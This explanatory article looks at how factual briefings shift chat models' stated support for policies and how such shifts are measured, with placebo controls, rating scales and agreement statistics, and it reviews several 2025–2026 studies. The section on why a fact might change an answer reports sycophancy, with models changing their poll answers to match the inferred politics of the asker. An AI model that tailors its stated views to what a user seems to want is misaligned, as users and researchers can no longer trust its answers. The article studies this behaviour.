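# How factual information changes language models' stated support for policies, and whether different models move the same way

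## What does it mean to say that a language model supports a policy?

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that writes replies to whatever a user types. If the user types a question from an opinion poll ("How far do you favour a carbon tax, from 1 to 5?"), the reply will usually contain a number. Researchers have collected such numbers in bulk since about 2023, partly to find out whether the models have political leanings and partly in the hope of polling models in place of people. Some researchers then give the model a text about the policy to read and ask the question again.

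A model's *stated support* for a policy is the rating or choice it gives when someone asks how far it favours that policy. Researchers ask once, give the model a text to read, called a *briefing*, and then ask again. The *shift* is support after the briefing minus support before it, and its *direction* is whether support rose or fell, regardless of size. Since many laws combine several measures, researchers may also ask about a single measure, or *provision*, which a person could oppose while liking the rest of the law.

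None of these terms implies that a model has convictions. Even researchers who write about a model's "beliefs" tend to use the word in a limited sense. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), for example, uses it for whatever helps to explain and predict a model's behaviour, and leaves open whether a model believes things as a person does. "The model supports the policy" means that the model gave a supporting answer under particular conditions, and the answer depends heavily on those conditions.

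### From text prediction to a rating

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model's rating of a policy is one such pick. Suppose that after a poll question the model gives "support" a probability of 0.6 and "oppose" 0.4. Someone who asks once sees only one of those answers. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), researchers asked OLMo-7B, a small open model, each of a set of survey questions 100 times, and the share of each answer was very close to the probability the model had computed for it.

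A setting called temperature affects how often a model gives its less likely answer. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If "support" has a probability of 0.6 and the other answer 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.2 turns them into about 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature near zero produces "support" every time. A model can therefore answer consistently even when its original probabilities are fairly close. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) submitted the same respondent profile ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or more on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one of the two questions. The low temperature may explain some of the consistency.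 *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a temperature of 0.5 and four separate runs because a model at zero would repeat essentially the same answer, hiding the spread.

Researchers also need to get a clear answer from a system built to write prose. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods across 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. These include reading the probability of the first token, forcing the model to output one of the listed options, asking it for a probability for every option, and letting it write freely and then classify its own text. The choice of method changed the results substantially. When the team reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters, the larger models mostly kept their answer under forced output (agreement of 0.74, where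 1 is perfect) but often changed it when the team used first-token probabilities (0.27). Rewording the question can also change the answers.

### Where default leanings come from

The *default model* is a chat model that answers with no assigned character. Two obvious sources of its leanings are pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they show it examples of good replies, then adjust it towards the replies preferred by human raters or by models used in their place. Either stage can influence the model's answer about rent control, even if nobody decided what that answer should be.

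In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that training data had influenced the political stances of three small model families whose training data is public. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios ranging from about 1.7 to 1 up to 6.3 to 1 in the example replies used to train OLMo 3. The team then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice sites, 2,160 times each, and compared the models' stances in eight policy areas with those in the documents. The correlation averaged 0.88. In OLMo 3, the only family in which every training stage could be inspected, the direction of the stances was set before post-training, which changed only their strength.

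That is suggestive, but each correlation rests on eight points, and nobody altered the data to see whether the answers changed. Post-training can also do more than amplify existing leanings. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B and its post-trained version a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The pre-trained model scored within the human range on three of the four scales, and the post-trained model scored significantly lower on the same three. This comparison covers only one pair of models and measures general outlook rather than support for policies. Both stages probably contribute, but outsiders cannot measure how much each contributes in commercial models without access to their training data.

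### Default answers, personas and predictions

Researchers can ask a language model about a policy in different ways. They can ask the default model, "Do you support a universal basic income?" They can also give the model a *persona*, a description of a person it should answer as: "You are a 58-year-old Republican from Ohio. Do you support a universal basic income?" Or they can ask it to predict public opinion: "What share of Americans support a universal basic income?" A model could answer no, yes and 45 per cent without contradicting itself, and a headline that "AI backs basic income" could be based on any of these three types of question.

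Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and compared the answers with those of people in 13 combinations of country and language. On a scale where 0 means identical, GPT-5.4's answers in English, with no added instruction, were about 0.34 from the human ones. Telling it to answer as a person from the country reduced that gap by 0.03, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced it by 0.07. Prediction also reduced the gap more for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two instructions had equally small effects. Most of the gap remained in every case, partly because a single answer cannot match the range of answers people give.

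### One policy, four tasks

Stated support varies with the task even when no persona is involved. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, to six models. They began with a forced choice: here are two opposing positions, and if you had to come down on one side, which would it be? In fresh conversations they then set three other tasks:

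- Advocacy: write the strongest argument for a given side.
- Hypothetical: a user reports being asked the question, mentions leaning one way, and wants help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user leans one way and faces the decision personally.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the team set the signs so that a positive score favours the side the model took in the forced choice. The team ran each task three times for each side and got one score per side for each question. If *a* is the score when the user's request favours the model's own pick and *b* is the score when it favours the opposite side, then (*a* + *b*)/2 measures how much the model's pick affects its replies ("own influence") and (*a* − *b*)/2 measures how much the request does ("ask influence"). A model that always follows the user has an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

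When asked to advocate, all six models almost always argued for whichever side the user requested, with an average ask influence of 3.87 across all topics. The models differed more when the user wanted help thinking instead of a speech, as these results for the 50 policy questions in the hypothetical task show.

| Model | Strength of forced choice (0–4) | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
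|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by a further half point on average across all topics, while own influence did not change. The models followed the user's preference less when the user asked for advice.

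Muse and Sonnet show why it is hard to say what a model supports. In conversation, both nearly always decline to reach a verdict on policy, but under forced choice Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Muse's forced answers could be its position or a product of the question format. Pradhan and colleagues define "position" as forced-choice behaviour and do not claim that it shows belief. They do have some evidence that it is more than an artefact. In Ministral, which follows the user most closely, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could recover the forced-choice side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, while the visible reply went along with the user. This evidence is limited because each task used a single English template and every user said which way they leaned. Experiments on briefings mostly collect ratings or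 choices, so a shift in those answers may not carry over to the advice the same model would give.

### Why a fact might change the answer

The simplest possibility is that the model lacks the fact, for example because a legislature drafted the bill after the model's training text ends. Another possibility is that the fact is in the training text but has little effect on a one-word rating until the briefing puts it before the question. A model may be able to explain at length that sales taxes fall hardest on poor households, yet give a sales tax a rating that doesn't reflect this. In that case, the briefing makes a fact the model already has more salient.

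A less flattering explanation is that the briefing implies which answer the asker wants. A text that lists four harms and no benefits suggests its writer's opinion, and training on human ratings can reward models for agreeing with the user, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested the effect of such hints by giving six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 most partisan questions from a bank of US polls. With no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. Adding one sentence that identified the asker as a conservative Republican, but gave no information about any policy, lowered the share to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%, perhaps because the models already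 assumed that the anonymous asker had similar views. On a smaller set of questions, they picked the Democratic option 75% of the time when asked what the asker wanted to hear.

The experiment varied who was asking and did not include briefings, so it doesn't measure how much of a briefing's effect comes from this kind of accommodation. It does show that some shifts are not responses to facts.

### How information moves people

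People's support shifts with information too, and for a similar mix of reasons. Much of the research concerns the *endorsement cue*, a statement of who backs or opposes a policy. In an experiment described on the London School of Economics blog site (LSE, 2019), Democrats favored whichever of sales and income taxes their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to separate the effects of knowing more from those of thinking harder. Policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, adds that the effect varied by issue and that some people may read policy details for signals about where their own group stands, which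 would resemble a model inferring which answer is wanted.

Whether support for a policy rises or falls depends on which fact people hear. *Clues From Polling About How Opinion Might Change*, by the head of KFF, a US health policy research organisation, describes polling during the debate over the 2025 Republican budget bill. Support for requiring Medicaid recipients to work fell from 68% to 40% after supporters heard that the rule would have little effect on employment. It rose from 68% to 79% after opponents heard that the savings could help to fund care for poor children and disabled people. KFF gave each argument to the people whose minds it might change, so the design determined the direction of each shift and only the size was a finding. KFF also notes that the arguments it tests may not be wholly factual, because it wants to imitate a real debate.

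### Silicon sampling

If models could reproduce movements like these, a pollster could use *silicon sampling* to test a hundred briefings in an afternoon. This method replaces a survey of people with many answers from a model prompted with personas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the usual procedure as writing a set of personas, treating each call to the model as one person's answer, and adding up the results. Pew Research Center describes the practice more loosely, as asking AI what the public thinks, which does not distinguish persona answers from predictions of public opinion. The distinction matters because models are better at describing a spread of opinion than at producing it one persona at a time.

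The practice has spread beyond academic papers. Kumagae and Kaneko observe in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) that synthetic populations increasingly replace human ones. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Karpas interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups for political campaigns. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne mentions in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that a start-up, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems for predicting human behaviour. Survey professionals are warier. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), a task force report for the US association of opinion researchers, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues see serious risks to validity when synthetic answers are used beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. Smith reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human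 Survey-Takers?* (2026) that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

Someone choosing between briefings may be able to tolerate an error in the size of a predicted effect. A campaign that expects a text to add ten points of support and gets four has still picked a text that helps. But if the text raises support among simulated voters and lowers it among real ones, the campaign spends money on a text that hurts it. A larger silicon sample offers little protection, because the same model produces every persona, and any tendency it has to move the wrong way can affect all of them.

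## How is a shift in support measured, and what can produce a false one?

The shift in support is a model's answer after a briefing minus its answer to the same question before the briefing. This difference includes the effect of everything that changed between the two answers. Asking the question again can change the answer, and so can putting any long text in front of the question.

### Choosing provisions and asking twice

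If a question covers a whole law and support falls, researchers can't tell which part of the law caused the fall. Asking about each provision separately avoids this. To compare models with people, researchers also need questions that people have answered before and after reading the same material. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, took theirs from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 US voters answered a survey, read balanced briefings, discussed them and answered the survey again. They dropped 35 of its 107 questions, for reasons such as being asked only once or testing knowledge. Of the remaining 72, 47 concern policy. The others cover matters such as factual claims and opinions of the opposing party, where a changed answer isn't a shift in support for a policy.

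The choice of provisions can also favour one direction. A provision that a model already rates 9.8 out of 10 can gain only 0.2 points but can lose many more. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that something similar affected their results, because the models' first answers to 51 political questions leaned progressive and so had more room to move in the conservative direction.

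In Wali and Tayyab's experiment, the model doesn't see its first answer when it gives the second. They send each question as a new request containing the persona, the question and a 0–10 scale, and the second request differs only in having the briefing at the top. They chose this design because the human participants filled in the second survey without seeing their earlier answers. They argue that showing the model its first answer and asking whether it would revise it would measure a different capacity.

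There is good evidence that the two designs give different results. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six personas debate Korean policy questions for three rounds. When the prompt did not state a persona's starting position, about half of the personas changed side. Adding one line that restated the position sharply reduced this movement in all six models tested. Removing a persona's own earlier contributions from the prompt restored the movement, but removing an ally's did not. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar tendency for models to keep their own earlier answers. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible first answer to a different model. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the first answer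 shown and 31.3% with it hidden.

Asking the second question in a new conversation is therefore closer to a survey, while continuing the same conversation is closer to how people use chatbots. Either method can be reasonable, but if one model sees its first answer and another doesn't, a difference between their shifts may come from that rather than from the briefing.

### Choices and ratings

The simplest answer format is a choice between "support" and "oppose". A single choice registers a shift only when the model switches sides, so it captures a move from barely opposing a policy to barely supporting it but misses a move from strong to mild opposition. Ratings from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100 can detect both.

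The response format can change which kind of argument appears to move a model more. Geng and colleagues had models try to persuade one another about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and measured the effects with both binary choices and 0–100 ratings. GPT-5 changed its choices more often in response to information (72.7%) than to appeals to values (60.8%), but its ratings moved more in response to appeals to values (35.6 points on average) than to information (29.4 points).

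Models don't necessarily use the extra precision that a 0–100 scale offers over a 0–10 scale. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to simulate answers about retirement and saving. The answers were spread more smoothly when the model could choose any number from 0 to 100 than when it had to choose a multiple of ten, which made them bunch around a few values. If a model keeps giving the same few numbers, a small effect may leave its rating unchanged or move it by a full step. Averaging over many runs helps if the runs differ.

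The choice of rating scale can change a score. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature, such as the number of points or whether the scale included negative numbers, moved scores by roughly a tenth of the scale on average. For political leaning, 13–15% of texts ended up in a different third of the scale. Scoring someone else's text is a different task from stating support, so these figures may not carry over. Using the same scale before and after the briefing should remove much of the problem, because a constant offset cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparisons between experiments that used different scales are less reliable.

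### Why a percentage of changed answers has no direction

Some results are reported as the percentage of answers that changed, which doesn't show whether support rose or fell. Suppose a model answers 100 policy questions, reads something, and changes 20 of its answers. The figure is 20% whether all 20 changes are towards support, which raises support by 20 points, or 10 are towards support and 10 towards opposition, which leaves it unchanged overall. Geng and colleagues report that Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading political texts, and they give the net direction separately.

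Their summary of the 0–100 ratings also needs care, because it counts movement away from the model's first stance as positive, whether that is a rise from below 50 or a fall from above 50. A model that goes from 30 to 50 and one that goes from 70 to 50 both score +20, although support rose in the first and fell in the second. This is a sensible way to measure how persuadable a model is, but it doesn't measure shift as defined here.

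A formula that counts movement away from a model's first stance as positive can also turn noise into an effect. If a model rates a policy 40 or 60 at random, with equal probability and regardless of the text it is given, its second rating averages 50 whatever its first rating was. That average is ten points above a first rating of 40 and ten points below a first rating of 60. The formula counts both differences as positive, so it gives an average shift of +10 for a text that had no effect. Subtracting the first rating from the second gives an average of zero, because the rises and falls cancel.

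### Subtracting what the briefing didn't do

The most basic control is to ask the question again with no text in between. Jang and colleagues did this with their personas and found that 16% of answers changed, ranging from 5% to 30% across the six models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that some methods for making personas less stereotyped work mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. When a Qwen model answered the same questions twice as each persona, these methods reached only 33–59% of the consistency that people showed over ten days. Opinions changed about twice as much in the simulated panel as in the human one, so an experiment with such personas would record many changed answers even without a briefing.

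Random changes, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel out in an average, so they inflate the share of changed answers much more than the average shift. Wali and Tayyab set the temperature to zero, which should limit random variation, but they acknowledge that they had no baseline from repeated questions to show how much remained.

Repeating a question doesn't show how much the answers change simply because text was added to the prompt. To measure that, researchers replace the briefing with a placebo, a text unrelated to the policy that ideally matches the briefing in length and layout. Wali and Tayyab used Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, and these moved GPT-5.1's answers about the opposing party further than the political briefing did.

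An invented example shows how the controls fit together. A researcher asks a model many times about one provision, under four conditions:

| Condition | Average support (0–10) | Change from first question |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 6.0 | – |
| Question repeated, no text | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| Question repeated after placebo text | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Question repeated after briefing | 7.1 | +1.1 |

The raw shift is 1.1 points, but support also rises by 0.5 when the model reads a placebo text about pasta, so the briefing's own effect is 7.1 − 6.5 = 0.6. The model answers a second time in the placebo condition too, so subtracting another 0.2 for repetition would count it twice. The repeated question is still useful because it splits the false 0.5 points into 0.2 from asking again and 0.3 from adding text of any kind.

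The corrected figure is a difference between two averages, so it is noisier than either one. Suppose each average rests on 100 independent answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each average then has a standard error of 1.5/√100 = 0.15, and the difference has a standard error of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21. This gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.4 on either side, so an effect of 0.6 would be fairly secure, but an effect of 0.3 could easily be chance. More runs would narrow the margin, but only for that model and that exact prompt.

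The correction also assumes that the effects add up, which is doubtful near the ends of the scale. A placebo text about pasta can remove the effect of reading any text, but it contains no hint of what the asker thinks about the policy. If a one-sided briefing moves the model by suggesting which answer the asker wants, the corrected figure of 0.6 still includes that effect.

### Agreement bias, option order and refusals

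Many surveys ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement. Some models tend to agree with statements whatever they contain, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) guards against this by adding open-ended answers to its agree/disagree questions. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) instead gives the model each statement and its negation, such as "Abortions should be legal" and "Abortions should not be legal", with answers from −2 to +2.

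Asking a model about both a statement and its negation separates its actual leaning, *s*, from its habit of agreeing, *a*. In a simplified form, the model answers *s* + *a* to the normal statement and −*s* + *a* to the negated one, so half the difference between the answers is *s* and half their sum is *a*. A model that answers +1.5 and −0.5 has a leaning of 1 and an agreement bias of 0.5. Brockers and colleagues estimate these quantities with a fuller statistical model, which also allows for the influence of a discussion partner. A constant agreement bias would cancel out when the researcher subtracts the answer given before a briefing from the answer given after it. Reversed wording matters because the briefing might change the bias, for instance by making the model more compliant in general.

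The order of the options can matter just as much, as Ahnert and colleagues found when they compared answer formats. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models reacted to changes of wording that don't affect people, so a question that pollsters have tested thoroughly on people may still work poorly for a model. In an extreme case, the pre-trained version of Mistral Nemo answered every policy question with whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first. If a researcher had swapped the options between the first and second round of questions, the model would have appeared to reverse its position on every policy. Jang and colleagues avoid labels and randomise the order.

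Refusals can create an apparent shift even when no rating changes. Suppose a model rates a provision 4 in half of its runs and 8 in the other half, for an average of 6. After a briefing, it refuses to answer in the runs that would have given a 4. The remaining answers average 8, so support appears to rise by 2 points. Researchers should count refusals before and after the briefing and report any change as a separate result. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) handles missing answers more bluntly, by excluding a model if more than 10% of its answers are missing in any condition.

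### How much the framing of the prompt matters

The largest set of figures on prompt framing comes from a comparison of 43 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, with US voters, legislators and judges. For the comparison with voters, the researchers used 92 policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. In their standard prompt, they told the model to pretend to be a US voter and answer "support" or "oppose". They then repeated the questions with five variations of the prompt. In three, they kept the voter role but replaced "pretend" with a different verb. In the fourth, they asked the question without a role, and in the fifth, they told the model to answer as a language model.

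They compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If *p* is the share of questions on which the two sets of answers agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each answer occurs, then kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a model that supports half of the policies under both prompts, *c* is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers match.

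The researchers treated refusals and other non-answers as a third type of answer, so a model that stops answering loses agreement. These are the results for a selection of models, each compared with its own answers to the standard prompt:

| Model | Voter role, reworded | No role | "As an LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
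| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of 33 models | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The researchers conclude that their estimates of the models' ideology are not artefacts of the role-play wording. That seems fair for an overall position averaged over dozens of questions, but it is less reassuring for a single provision. If a model supports about half of the policies, a kappa of 0.77 means that roughly one answer in nine changes when the prompt uses a different verb. If a briefing changed one answer in nine, that might look like an effect of the information, even though a change of verb can change as many.

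A low kappa can also arise because a model switches sides between prompts or because it declines to choose under one of them. Without a role, GPT-OSS 120B has a kappa of only 0.49, but this rises to 0.87 on the questions where it picked a side both times, so most of its disagreement comes from declining to choose. GPT-5.4 took a side on nearly every question under both prompts, and its kappa on those questions is 0.52, so it did switch between support and opposition. The average includes only models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every variation, which excludes ten models. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked a side on 87% of questions when playing a voter and on 2% when it had no role. With all the models included, the average for answering "as an LLM" falls to 0.53.

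The team also repeated the questions, first with the options in the same order and then with them shuffled, and measured agreement using a version of kappa that handles more than two sets of answers. On the 2022 questions, shuffling lowered Claude Sonnet's agreement from 1.00 to 0.76 and Mistral Nemo's from 0.96 to 0.53. A model's answers can therefore be almost perfectly stable when the questions are repeated unchanged and still depend heavily on the arbitrary order of the options.

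None of these tests included a briefing, so they measure how stable stated support is, but not whether shifts are equally sensitive to framing. If a framing raises the first and second answers by the same amount, the shift won't change. But framing may not always affect both answers equally, since some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's shifts changed direction when Wali and Tayyab moved the persona description ahead of the briefing. The safest approach is to run the whole before-and-after procedure under several framings and check whether the shift stays in the same direction.

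### Comparing the direction of shifts

Once researchers have measured each model's shift on each policy, they can compare models by sign agreement, the share of policies on which two models, or a model and a human sample, shift in the same direction. If support rises in both models on 20 of 47 policies, falls in both on 12 and moves in opposite directions on 15, their sign agreement is 32/47, or 68%.

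Two models that move up or down at random, with equal probability, move the same way half the time. With five models, each of the other four has a one-in-two chance of matching the first, so all five agree with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Across the 47 policies in Wali and Tayyab's set, that comes to about 3 unanimous policies. Seven or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the policies are independent of one another. Provisions of a single law probably aren't independent, so chance could produce counts further from 3.

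Even a result well above 3 might only reflect a general tendency for support to rise. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of increasing its support for any policy, perhaps because reading any text nudges it upwards, and the models are otherwise unrelated. All five will then move the same way on 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or 33%, of policies, which is about 15 out of 47. This agreement would appear even if the briefings had nothing to do with the policies. Researchers should therefore apply the placebo correction before they compare directions, and calculate the chance level from how often each model actually moves up and down. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement in a similar way.

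Counting only whether shifts are positive or negative also treats tiny movements as real shifts. Two models that shift by +0.02 and −0.02 count as disagreeing, although neither has meaningfully moved, while two that shift by +0.02 and +0.9 count as agreeing. Researchers need a third category for shifts near zero. Wali and Tayyab call it "rigidity" when a model barely moves despite reading the briefing.

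The share of answers in that category depends heavily on where its boundary is set. On policy questions, 50–76% of the individual persona answers from Wali and Tayyab's five models moved by less than one point, compared with 33% of the human answers. With a two-point boundary, the figures are 84–94% for the models and 52% for people. An average over many answers varies less than a single answer, so its band can be much narrower. A reasonable choice is the range of shifts that occur when the model reads only placebo text, set before anyone looks at the effects of the briefings.

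The third category, for shifts near zero, also changes how often models agree by chance. If half of all shifts are near zero and the rest divide evenly between up and down, two unrelated models would fall in the same category 37.5% of the time, mostly because neither has moved. Five unrelated models would all gain support or all lose it on only about 1 policy in 512.

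## Which way do chat models move after reading about political questions?

The most direct test would give several default models a neutral fact sheet on named provisions and ask for their support before and after, but nobody seems to have published one. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used neutral official texts about real policies but never asked the models to answer without a text. Extra neutral detail changed few answers. Geng and colleagues did ask before and after, but their models read political books and speeches, most of which contain few facts about the policies in question. These long partisan texts mostly moved models towards the author's politics, though by very different amounts.

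### Official booklets on Swiss referendums

Before each federal referendum, the Swiss government sends voters a booklet about the proposals. Barmettler gave nine models (including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20) the booklets for 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told each model to vote yes or no. The text came in three versions: a short summary, the summary plus factual background, and the whole booklet with the arguments for and against.

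The models' votes were 81–96% consistent across the three versions, and only Grok moved systematically. It voted yes on 6% of the referendums after reading the summary and on 25% after reading the whole booklet. That rise comes from seven changed votes, and Grok answered only 36 of the 48 questions in the longer version. The rise is also hard to place on a left-right scale, because with the summary alone Grok had rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. It therefore seems to have started with a bias toward the status quo.

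Adding background to the summary gives the models more facts but no new arguments, so this comparison is probably the closest thing to a fact-sheet test so far. However, Barmettler reports consistency only for all three versions together, not for this comparison alone. The votes may also have stayed stable for reasons other than facts having no effect. The summary may already contain the facts that matter, and a yes/no vote misses smaller movements. The models may also have seen the referendums in training, since GPT-5.4's votes matched the popular result 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these to check (eight for some models).

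Reading had a much larger effect on whether some models answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in German when it had only the summary and 13% when it had the whole booklet. Grok's refusal rate rose from under 9% to between 22% and 27% with the two longer versions. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, like Gemini, refused less when given more to read. It refused 83% of questions about its stance on gun control until the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Such a model may give almost no answers before reading to compare with those it gives afterward.

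Barmettler also gave the models a Swiss election questionnaire. On the questionnaire they agreed most with left-wing parties, while on the referendums most of them agreed more with centrist ones. The two sets of questions cover different proposals and use different answer scales, and the questionnaire prompts already contained arguments on both sides, so the comparison provides very little evidence about whether reading concrete detail moves models to the right. It does give some indication of how much a model's apparent politics depend on the questions.

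### Fourteen political texts

Geng and colleagues asked six models to choose between supporting and opposing statements on 51 topics, such as rent control, a TikTok ban and insurance cover for IVF. The models then read one of 14 texts, cut off at 80,000 words, and answered again with the text still in the conversation. The team classed half the texts as conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. The progressive half included Karl Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. In a second version of the task, the models received only a title and had to research the work on the web.

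The team also measured actions by giving the models small tasks in which one choice implied support for a policy. The table shows how often answers and actions changed, averaged over the texts.

| Model | Conservative answers at the start | Answers changed by reading | Answers changed by research | Actions changed by reading | Actions changed by research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 41.3% | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
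| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21.6% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.5% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

All six models changed more answers after reading than after research, although the gap was about two points or less for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Geng and colleagues' explanation is that research agents tend to keep short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, so the model reads much less of the original text.

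The averages hide a lot of variation between texts. GPT-5 changed one answer out of 51 after Burke and 16 after *Mandate for Leadership*. One might suspect that this is because *Mandate for Leadership* is full of concrete policy proposals, while Burke was writing about eighteenth-century France. Claude doesn't fit that explanation. It changed 43% of its answers after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 41% after Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, both works of political thought, but only 25.5% after *Mandate for Leadership*. (The results for individual texts give GPT-5 an average of 10.4%, lower than the 13.5% in the summary figures. For the other three models with such results, the two agree.)

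### Do models move towards the politics of the text?

Geng and colleagues say that in-depth reading consistently moved all the models' stated answers in the political direction of the source. Jiayi Geng, the lead researcher, repeats this in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), saying that models shift toward conservative views after reading conservative texts and toward progressive views after reading progressive ones.

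We can't confirm this from the percentages of changed answers, because they don't show which way the answers moved, but the paper's 0–100 ratings can help. A positive figure means the model moved away from its first stance. The figures are averages of the results for individual texts, which the paper gives for four models.

| Model | Answers changed, conservative texts | Answers changed, progressive texts | Rating movement, conservative texts | Rating movement, progressive texts |
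|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 34% | 20% | +37.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 9% | +13.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 11% | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 6% | +6.1 | −0.5 |

Models moved away from their first stance after reading conservative texts, and this held across all four models and all seven texts. That movement should mostly be to the right, because all four gave mostly progressive answers at the start. The progressive texts barely moved the ratings, perhaps partly because those first answers left less room to move further left.

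For conservative texts, the claim looks broadly right, but "consistently" is probably too strong. The paper also charts each model's net shift between supporting and opposing policies. On this measure, GPT-5, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek appear to become more conservative after the conservative texts, while Gemini and GPT-OSS appear to become slightly more progressive, by 5.1 and 0.6 points. After the progressive texts, every model appears to become more progressive except DeepSeek, for which the chart gives no net figure.

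Gemini is an exception. If its choices became more progressive after both kinds of text, any long text in the conversation may have this effect on it. A placebo text of the same length would test this, but Geng and colleagues don't report using one.

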